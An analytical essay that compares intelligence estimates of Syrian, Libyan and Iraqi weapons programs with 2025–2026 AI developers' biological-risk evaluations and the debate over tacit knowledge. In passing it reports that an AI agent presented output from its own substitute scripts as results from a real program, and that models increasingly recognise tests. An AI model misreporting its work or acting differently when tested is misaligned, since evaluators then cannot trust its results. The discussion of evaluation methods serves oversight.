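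Analysts also considered what else the building might be. It had no power lines, so it was not meant to generate electricity. It was poorly suited to research, and Syria already had better facilities for that. It had water pipes from the river, but no turbines or fuel tanks for an oil-fired power station and no pipes for irrigation. The analysts also asked whether North Korea might be building the reactor for its own use, and decided it was for Syria.

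Assad told a Qatari newspaper that the building was "a military site under construction", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The tubes and the vessel could disprove his claim, but Syria's secrecy could not, because governments hide ordinary military sites too.

### Four judgments with separate levels of confidence

The agencies gave President Bush four conclusions and graded each one separately:

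| Judgment | Confidence when Israel struck | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of visits, meetings and purchases |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterward | The design, North Korean officials in the area, a cargo shipment |
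| The reactor was meant to make plutonium for weapons | Low | No other sensible use for it, but no sign of the rest of a weapons program |

The last judgment was weak because a reactor is only the middle step in making a weapon. Syria would also have needed uranium fuel, a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and a weapon design. The officials could not or would not point to any of these. When a reporter asked about the missing reprocessing plant, one of them conceded that the project "makes no sense without that".

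The officials nevertheless believed that the reactor was for weapons. One explained that "low" confidence did not mean they were less sure, only that they had less evidence and were relying more on inference. The official was distinguishing confidence from likelihood, but they never stated a likelihood, and the reporters were visibly confused. One asked whether the Americans had told the Israelis they had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons. On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. "Low confidence" and "good reason to believe" are compatible, but few people who heard only one of these descriptions would have guessed the other.

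Because the agencies judged the evidence for a reactor separately from the evidence for a bomb, officials could see that the first was strong and the second thin. A single verdict on "Syria's nuclear weapons program" would have had to understate the first or overstate the second.

### What the IAEA found later

Syria let the IAEA visit the site once, in June 2008, after burying the remains. Inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. Syria also said it had sought graphite and barite for civilian purposes, but the IAEA (2010) noted that both could also be used to build a reactor. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board complained in a resolution (IAEA, 2011) that Syria had refused to discuss the matter seriously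 since the visit.

Little more emerged until Assad fell in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden storage site, which inspectors visited in August. They had to tear down walls to reach the material, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Behind the walls were about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its own plant. At Al Kibar, excavators uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

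The high-confidence judgment was therefore right. The fuel supply missing from the 2008 account did exist, so it would have been a mistake to treat that gap as a sign of peaceful intent. The agencies were still right to report low confidence in a weapons purpose in 2007, because they had to grade the evidence they had. The new findings make that purpose more probable, but a plan to reprocess fuel is not a weapon design. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the reactor was very efficient at producing material for weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged".

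North Korea's role is also unsettled. The IAEA's board voted unanimously in September 2026 to end the investigation. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, objects that the board did so without establishing who the North Korean suppliers were. Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, told the board that Britain supported the vote but asked for further reports on where the material had come from.

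### Two governments and one body of evidence

The United States and Israel exchanged intelligence on the reactor and discussed what to do about it. American officials considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and bombed the building on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. According to the American officials, Israel neither sought nor received approval from the United States.

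Nothing in their account suggests that the Israelis thought a weapons program was more likely than the Americans did. Israel had more to lose if the reactor started, and American analysts thought that could happen within weeks or months. Two governments can agree on a probability and still act differently if a false alarm or a missed threat would harm one more than the other.

The United States and Israel differed again over what remained of the Al Kibar project. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel threatened to bomb a Syrian site storing nuclear material from the project if Syria did not remove the material or tried to access it. In the summer of 2026, Israeli observers saw movements there that they interpreted as an attempt to access it. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria.

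### What these estimates had that the Iraq estimate lacked

Direct access to the evidence helped the agencies in Libya and Syria because that evidence could distinguish a secret nuclear project from other explanations. The centrifuge shipments to Libya and the vessel at Al Kibar were far more probable if there was such a project than if there was not. The agencies also had direct access to Iraq's aluminum tubes, but the tubes fitted both nuclear and non-nuclear explanations, and most of the agencies drew the wrong conclusion.

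Agreement between different kinds of source also helped. In Syria, the photographs, the satellite images and the demolished building could each have contradicted the others. By contrast, almost all the reporting on Iraq's mobile biological plants came from one man, although the four sources looked just as varied.

The success is harder to credit to separate judgments and stated gaps. The Syrian assessment had both, but the Libyan estimates gave dates without likelihoods and were still right about the equipment. The 2002 Iraq estimate even acknowledged that there was little specific information about the chemical stockpile, then expressed high confidence that it existed. An admitted gap protects readers only if the confidence level reflects it. An official at the Syrian briefing said that the agencies had learned from earlier experience to separate evidence from assessment. This probably made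 their report more honest, but analysts without that experience would also have recognized a reactor in the photographs.

Differences in procedure don't obviously explain why the Syria estimate held up better than the Iraq one. Critics of the Iraq estimate wanted wider review and more open argument. For Syria, the president restricted knowledge of the intelligence to a small group centered on the CIA, though officials said that all the agencies contributed. The judgment about the reactor held up even though fewer people checked it. This doesn't justify secrecy, because a small group with a bad source would have had fewer chances to discover its mistake.

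A comparison within Libya is more informative, because it holds the country and the agencies constant. The same intelligence services did well on nuclear equipment but could not tell whether Libya had a biological program. The WMD Commission found a similar split in Afghanistan. The agencies had been right that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear device, but its biological work turned out to be more advanced than they had thought. Together with the Soviet program, these cases suggest that the type of weapon matters a great deal, since a centrifuge plant or a reactor is much harder to disguise than a biological laboratory.

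Two successes are enough to disprove sweeping claims, such as that agencies always exaggerate weapons programs or that an estimate containing a known analytic fault must be wrong, but they don't establish how often a well-sourced estimate is right. Both of the clear successes were nuclear, and outsiders could check them only because one government gave up its program and another fell. Officials also chose what to disclose about Syria, and said they hoped disclosure would help their policies toward North Korea, Iran and Syria. The Commission doubted that the agencies were well placed to repeat their success in Libya.

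Intelligence agencies also nearly missed the Syrian reactor. Construction began in about 2001, and for most of the next six years they knew something was going on but not what or where. They identified the building a few months before the reactor could have started operating. Without the photographs, analysts in the summer of 2007 would have had as evidence only a plain building in the desert and a list of North Korean visitors.

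## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: acting on risks they could not rule out

In 2025 two American AI developers released models under stricter safeguards against biological weapons without having concluded that the models needed them. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. Both companies acted on a suspicion they had not confirmed, whereas American agencies in 2002 had stated a suspicion about Iraq as a finding, with high confidence.

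Nobody can check the two companies' judgments the way inspectors checked the estimates on Libya, because the judgments are about what an unknown person might manage to do with a model's help. But both companies published many of their test results, so outsiders can follow most of the reasoning.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must add the same safeguards if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

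Anthropic's testers used rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is easy enough that failing it is good evidence that the dangerous capability is absent. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence that the capability is present. Most were rule-out tests, because a rule-in test typically requires a trial with human participants, which is harder to run. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reported these results for biology:

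| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable; 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Higher, as was the previous model's |
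| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |
| Design of viral DNA fragments that fit together and also evade DNA suppliers' screening | Success at both for at least one pathogen | Success at one or the other, never both |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The plan-writing trial came closest to testing the real concern. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25 percent and the group with Claude 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical error.

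The ratio was under the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out. That was sensible, given how few people took part. If the unaided group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8, and one or two weaker participants could shift the average of a group that small by as much. The trial was also better at clearing a model than at convicting one. With the unaided group at 25 percent, perfect plans from the aided group would have given a ratio of only 4, so the ratio could not have reached 5 however dangerous the model was. (The alternative line of 0.8 was out of reach too, if it means the difference between the two averages, which could not exceed 0.75.)

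Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They noted substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic was confident that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold of substantial help to state weapons programs, but it could not rule out the lower threshold, for people with basic training. Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the plan-writing trial, yet Anthropic did not clear it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks. Those scores fell in a middle zone that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic judged the model to be below the lower threshold. The company made both decisions by weighing all the results together. This is defensible, since Claude Sonnet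 4's ratio in the trial was only 1.7 and Deloitte's specialists found it clearly weaker. But an outsider who knew only the scores and the thresholds could not have confidently predicted either decision.

Anthropic also wrote that it did not know how the help it had measured in the test would translate into real help, or how far a lack of hands-on laboratory skill would hold an attacker back.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two practical reasons for adding safeguards before the company knew whether its model required them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them, and it expected to need time to improve them. The safeguards included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model. Anthropic added that it might return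 to its ordinary protections if further testing showed that they were enough.

Anthropic protected the model as if it were dangerous while continuing to write that it had not determined whether the model was. It kept its precautions separate from its beliefs, unlike the analysts who presumed that Iraq had weapons because Iraq had not proved otherwise.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's equivalent policy requires special safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability, one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution.

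The agent's scores on written questions were similar to those of earlier models. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than they had. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored highest of the models tested but below the median of 42 percent for 19 scientists with doctorates. On a third set of questions, about tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63 percent, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none scored above the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus.

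Outside specialists saw more of a change. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the agent performed roughly like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but did better on tasks that required gathering information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that type, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

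OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts work with the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's wrong details could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This evidence does not fit neatly with OpenAI's definition of High, which concerns novices, because the clearest benefit was to people with more experience.

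OpenAI explained its decision mainly by the trend across models. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company argued that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. The argument is a good one, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before could clear every model in a series and still end up with a dangerous one. But it also applies to every more capable model that follows, so a company that accepts it will find it hard ever to lower the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records the same decision for that model's reasoning version and refers back to ChatGPT agent.

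### Why failing a rule-out test says more than passing it

Suppose a dangerous model would pass a certain rule-out test 95 percent of the time, and an evaluator thinks beforehand that there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. How much the result should change the evaluator's mind depends on how often harmless models also pass. (These figures are invented.)

| Chance that a harmless model passes | Probability of danger if the model fails | Probability of danger if the model passes |
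|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 80% | 6% | 23% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a failure makes danger very unlikely, because a dangerous model would hardly ever fail. A pass raises the probability of danger to only 32 percent, because half of the harmless models pass too. Anyone making a biological weapon has to understand basic virology, but most people who understand it could not make one.

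In the last row, harmless models have become so good at the questions that the evaluator's estimate stays at 20 percent whatever the result. Developers call such a test saturated. By May 2025 this had happened to several of Anthropic's tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared, beat the expert average on the virology questions with images. In a programming task that Anthropic used to judge how well models work on their own, 15 of Claude Opus 4's 46 attempts (33 percent) met the standard. This exceeded the 20 percent limit, and the company stopped treating the task as a valid rule-out test.

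Once a model saturates all of a developer's rule-out tests, the developer can no longer use them to rule out danger, but saturation alone is not evidence of danger. "We could not rule it out" may therefore mean that a model has become more dangerous, or only that the tests have become too easy. Similarly, the inspectors' departure from Iraq in 1998 removed a source of reassurance without adding evidence of a weapons program.

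Harder tests restore some of the lost information, but they are difficult to calibrate. Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions on which SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 41 percent, and Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 percent. Anthropic didn't know what score would indicate a dangerous model, so it used the test only as weak evidence that little had changed. It warned that if scores on such questions rose gradually, models could cross an important threshold unnoticed.

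### What developers test and write now

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this version as placing less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

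Anthropic's uncertainty has shifted to a higher level of capability. In 2025, it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 could help people who had basic training, but confident that the model could not do much for a state program. In 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

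Even CB-1 was not a settled finding for that model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the release, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to develop such weapons. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This claims more than saying that it treats the model as CB-1, because it states a belief about the model rather than a decision about how to handle it. But it is not clear that Anthropic meant to claim more, and outside reviewers of the 5.1 system card still described the company as "treating" the model as CB-1.

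Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and kept its existing protections. Comparison saves work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one. Intelligence analysts sometimes inherited assumptions from earlier estimates in much the same way.

For CB-2, the threshold now in doubt, Anthropic relies heavily on trials with skilled people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Each of the 32 participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with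 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to overstate how new its ideas were and to cite studies only superficially related to the problem.

The model evidently saved these people a lot of time, though both time estimates are rough. The low feasibility scores are the main reason to think the model could not replace an expert. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the April system card, lists similar faults in Claude Mythos Preview, which over-engineered its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

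Mowshowitz agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have put it above. The complaint is fair, because a trial without a stated threshold leaves room for the kind of dispute that followed the spin tests of Iraq's aluminum tubes.

OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for biology and chemistry, and Critical, the next level up, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests for High and for Critical biological capability under separate headings, along with other assessments that are only informational.

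Some of OpenAI's newer tests seem designed to be harder for models to saturate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 experimental results, which they had not yet shared publicly, so a model could not look them up. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out on its own with harmless organisms. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. They measure skills closer to real research than a quiz does, but 21 results is a small sample, and a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

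SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found "mixed changes" in biological capability from earlier models but no sudden jump. Its most important finding was that an early version of the model, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. SecureBio had four days between getting access and delivering its preliminary findings, and under three weeks in all, whereas a National Intelligence Estimate normally takes months.

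Because developers now assume their models have reached the lower level of danger, their decisions depend more on safeguards than on whether a model is below a threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Such safeguards also block legitimate work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false positives.

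### Overreading a high score

People who overread an AI test usually take a high score on a proxy task as proof that a model could help someone make a usable weapon. On the virology questions in OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model tested beat the average human score of 40 percent, including GPT-4o, a much weaker model that OpenAI had never rated High. Anyone who took a score above the human average as proof of danger would have had to conclude that GPT-4o was dangerous too.

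The weapons cases are a reason to ask which rival explanations the testers checked. A model may score high because it found the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI initially reported that o3 scored 43 percent on the questions about faulty procedures, just above the experts' median. After OpenAI made further efforts to exclude answers the model could have looked up, the score fell below that median. Anthropic similarly found that models could do very well on some of its computational biology tasks by searching the literature or recalling published results. It did not take those scores at face value, because the tasks were meant to measure work on new pathogens.

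A high score may also reflect only part of the skill the test is supposed to measure. Claude Opus 4 crossed the rule-in line on one long virology task, but its improvement over earlier models there came mostly from designing genetic sequences rather than planning the laboratory work, and an attacker would need to do both.

Sometimes a model's output is misleading. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein-design program. The agent could not install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. A grader who looked only at the final answer could have concluded that the agent was able to use the program.

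Readers can read too much into a careful finding as easily as testers can into a score. Five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left the uncertainty out of its headline, although the article said only that the model "might" raise the risk. Condoleezza Rice's claim that Iraq's aluminum tubes were suited only to nuclear programs went further beyond the evidence, but it also began when someone dropped a qualification.

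Evidence from real use needs the same care. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that the company had strengthened its latest models' safeguards against dual-use biological research. Such cases are closer to the real danger than quiz results are. But "could have supported" describes what the research made possible, as "could be used in centrifuges" did for the tubes, and a scientist working on a vaccine might ask many of the same questions. To call one of these cases a weapons project, an investigator would need evidence that fits a weapons project better than ordinary research, such as a false affiliation or an effort to hide the purpose.

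### Underreading a low score

A low score is reassuring only if the testers would probably have found the capability if it existed. In the first row of the table of invented figures, a dangerous model fails the test 5 percent of the time. If weak elicitation raised that to 40 percent, a failure would lower the probability of danger from 20 percent only to about 17 percent, instead of to 2 percent. An evaluator using weak elicitation is in the position of the IAEA inspectors who visited only Iraq's declared buildings before 1991.

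During two of SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores dropped below o3's. SecureBio noticed that the product had apparently changed during testing and reported this along with the scores. Otherwise, a reader might have concluded that the newer model knew less about dangerous pathogens than o3.

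Scores also depend on how testers count attempts. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 percent on the creative biology questions, but its score rose to 81 percent when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for a novice working alone, but less so for someone who can test ideas in a laboratory or consult an expert.

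OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its evaluations were a "lower bound" on what the model could do. Participants in the Claude Mythos 5.2 trial reported significant problems with the software around the model, so the same model might have produced better plans with better software.

Testers sometimes find nothing because they have barely looked. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. Its September 2026 report covers the five cases it found, but readers can infer little from that number about how many it missed. Tests can also miss behavior that nobody thought to look for. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI agents under evaluation had behaved in ways the evaluators had not anticipated. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize tests, which is another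 reason not to treat a lack of findings as proof that a hazard is absent.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside review, agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2. But it noted that this judgment rested mostly on subjective evaluations by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its chemical and biological conclusions, though the company had done so for other risks. Agreement among a few experts who have seen the same tests is useful, but it is not independent confirmation of the kind available in Syria, where the photographs and the demolished building supported each other.

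The reviewers also noted that the model's low score on one task, modeling and designing RNA sequences, might reflect a small budget instead of a lack of ability, and that Anthropic could test this cheaply. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Those tokens cost $50 at Claude Fable 5.1 prices, and the reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget and publish how the score changed. A score that stayed flat would be much better evidence that the model lacked the skill, while one that kept climbing would mean the original test had stopped too early.

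## From knowledge and equipment to a working weapon

Most tests of AI models for biological danger measure knowledge that a model can put into words. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons, think such knowledge is a poor guide to who can make a weapon. They argue that American analysts overestimated the capabilities of states and terrorist groups by counting microbes, equipment and publications while neglecting practical skill, teamwork and management. If they are right, anyone who infers danger from a model's biology scores may be making the same mistake.

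*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses the work of Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Vogel uses the term "technological frame" for the habit of giving weight to technical factors and little to the people around them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces this habit to nuclear weapons in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The material for a nuclear bomb is very hard to get, so an analyst who tracks materials and equipment is following a real obstacle. Biological equipment is sold openly, so an analyst who applies the same method to biology finds no such obstacle and concludes that the weapon is easy to make.

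The criticism fits Libya, where American agencies equated buying centrifuges with being able to use them, but it doesn't explain the Soviet case, where they underestimated the country's capability.

### Programs that had the recipe

The best evidence for the critics comes from Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, which was to mass-produce an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the plant received a sample and about 400 pages of documentation, but its staff failed for two years to produce the weapon. Even after the designers came to work beside them, adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

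She describes a similar case at the Soviet virus institute at Koltsovo. Experienced weapons scientists trained its first staff, who included eminent virologists, but the staff still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told her that it had taken them about two decades to know their agents well enough.

Some of this skill is personal, and the person who has it may not be aware of it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. In one of her examples, from physics, Western laboratories could not match Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire and suspected that the Soviets had made them up. After the Cold War, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease the thread holding the sapphire with oil from human skin. The trick is easy to describe, but the British laboratory needed about a year of practice to get the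 same results.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that information and expertise do not guarantee a weapon, and that secret programs have the most difficulty because restricting who may talk to whom makes learning harder. She says that in Iraq, the scientists' specialties did not match the agents they worked on, and the government replaced competent people with loyal ones.

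Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a terrorist group that failed with biological weapons. It had spent four years trying to produce and spread two disease agents. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its staff had almost no relevant training, and when the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, it lost some of the skill it had acquired. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg 2005) adds that the cult never obtained a virulent strain. It therefore also lacked material, the factor that the critics say analysts overemphasize. Either problem would probably have been enough to make a group fail, so Aum's failure is weak evidence about whether a group with both a dangerous strain and a trained biologist would fail.

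The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, complicate the argument for both sides. Leitenberg thought the quality of the powder showed what was possible, but in 2005 nobody had identified the sender. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had acted alone. If so, one person could make the powder, but that person had spent a career acquiring the skill and had a government laboratory to work in.

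### What counts as success

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* makes the common argument that if biological weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorists would have succeeded. The argument has some force, but few groups have tried. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, notes that terrorists can often get the effect they want more cheaply with explosives. With so few attempts, successes would be rare even if the weapons were only moderately difficult to make.

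Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never makes clear what success means. In her reply, she defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, she says, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. But Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The bombs and warheads might have worked badly, but an analyst who told a general in 1990 that Iraq had no biological weapon would have given dangerous advice.

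Hymans also suspects that a weapon for killing civilians is easier to make than one for an army, which needs predictable effects and has to protect its own troops. He points out that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the leak was an accident involving an agent still under development, not the use of a weapon. That distinction is correct, but a terrorist might be content with an unfinished agent. Hymans's example is also limited, because the anthrax came from a military laboratory with trained staff.

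Biopreparat shows that a state can overcome these barriers even with bad management. But it had tens of thousands of employees, so its success doesn't show that a small group could do the same. The Soviet delays don't rule that out either, because the Soviet military wanted far more than a small group might accept.

### The argument applied to AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends her criticism to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She regards a model's instructions as explicit knowledge, like the documents sent to Stepnogorsk. A beginner can't tell when the instructions are wrong, and even correct ones don't give anyone laboratory skill or account for local conditions. She adds that most assessments cover only the design of an agent, although a weapon also has to survive production, testing and delivery. Peppin and colleagues similarly argue in *The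 Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that access to information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

Developers test for what they call tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions whose answers are meant to be known only to people who work in the field or have tried the procedure themselves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this definition too narrow, because somebody has already put into words any answer that fits in a multiple-choice question. A good score is evidence that the model has learned the tips experts pass on, but not that a reader could use them.

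Li, Pan and colleagues defend knowledge tests in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the other barriers and that some knowledge helps a person get around obstacles to obtaining materials. Both are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but neither makes a test score an estimate of danger.

### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers have been wrongly reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out their reasoning. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone articulates it. They divide the skill a project needs into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures,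 and ask whether a model could explain each one.

Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on the internet, but he carried out difficult chemical work and solved problems his instructions had not covered. They judge this work more complex than the laboratory operations used with animal viruses.

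Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they treat as a test case for other viruses. They think a user could get such help by giving an innocent reason for asking. They criticize existing tests for overlooking how much models help skilled people as well as beginners. They want better tests but concede that it may already be too late for these to do much good.

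Breivik is a good counterexample to any claim that an untrained person working alone can't master complex technical work. But he still needed practical skill, which he acquired by practicing and correcting his mistakes. Brent and McKelvey also chose him because he succeeded, and one success doesn't show how many others failed. And he worked with chemicals, which are more predictable than living microbes.

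The conversations are evidence that the models gave accurate information, but not that a beginner could act on it. Vogel had studied a New York laboratory that made the same virus in 2002. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a visiting researcher spent about a year there learning one manual step and then could not repeat it at home in Belgium.

Brent and McKelvey have a stronger case where a model differs from a document. When a batch failed at Stepnogorsk, the staff had 400 pages of instructions, but they could also ask the visiting designers what had gone wrong, and at least some of the answers must have been in words. A model can attempt such answers too, and Bengio and colleagues report that models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples do not separate what the visitors told their colleagues from what they showed them, so the Soviet record does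 not show how much of the barrier verbal advice alone would remove.

### From a test result to a risk estimate

Neither argument includes a numerical estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, gives one for a single scenario, in which a lone person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti consulted both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent, though he notes that their advice does not imply agreement.

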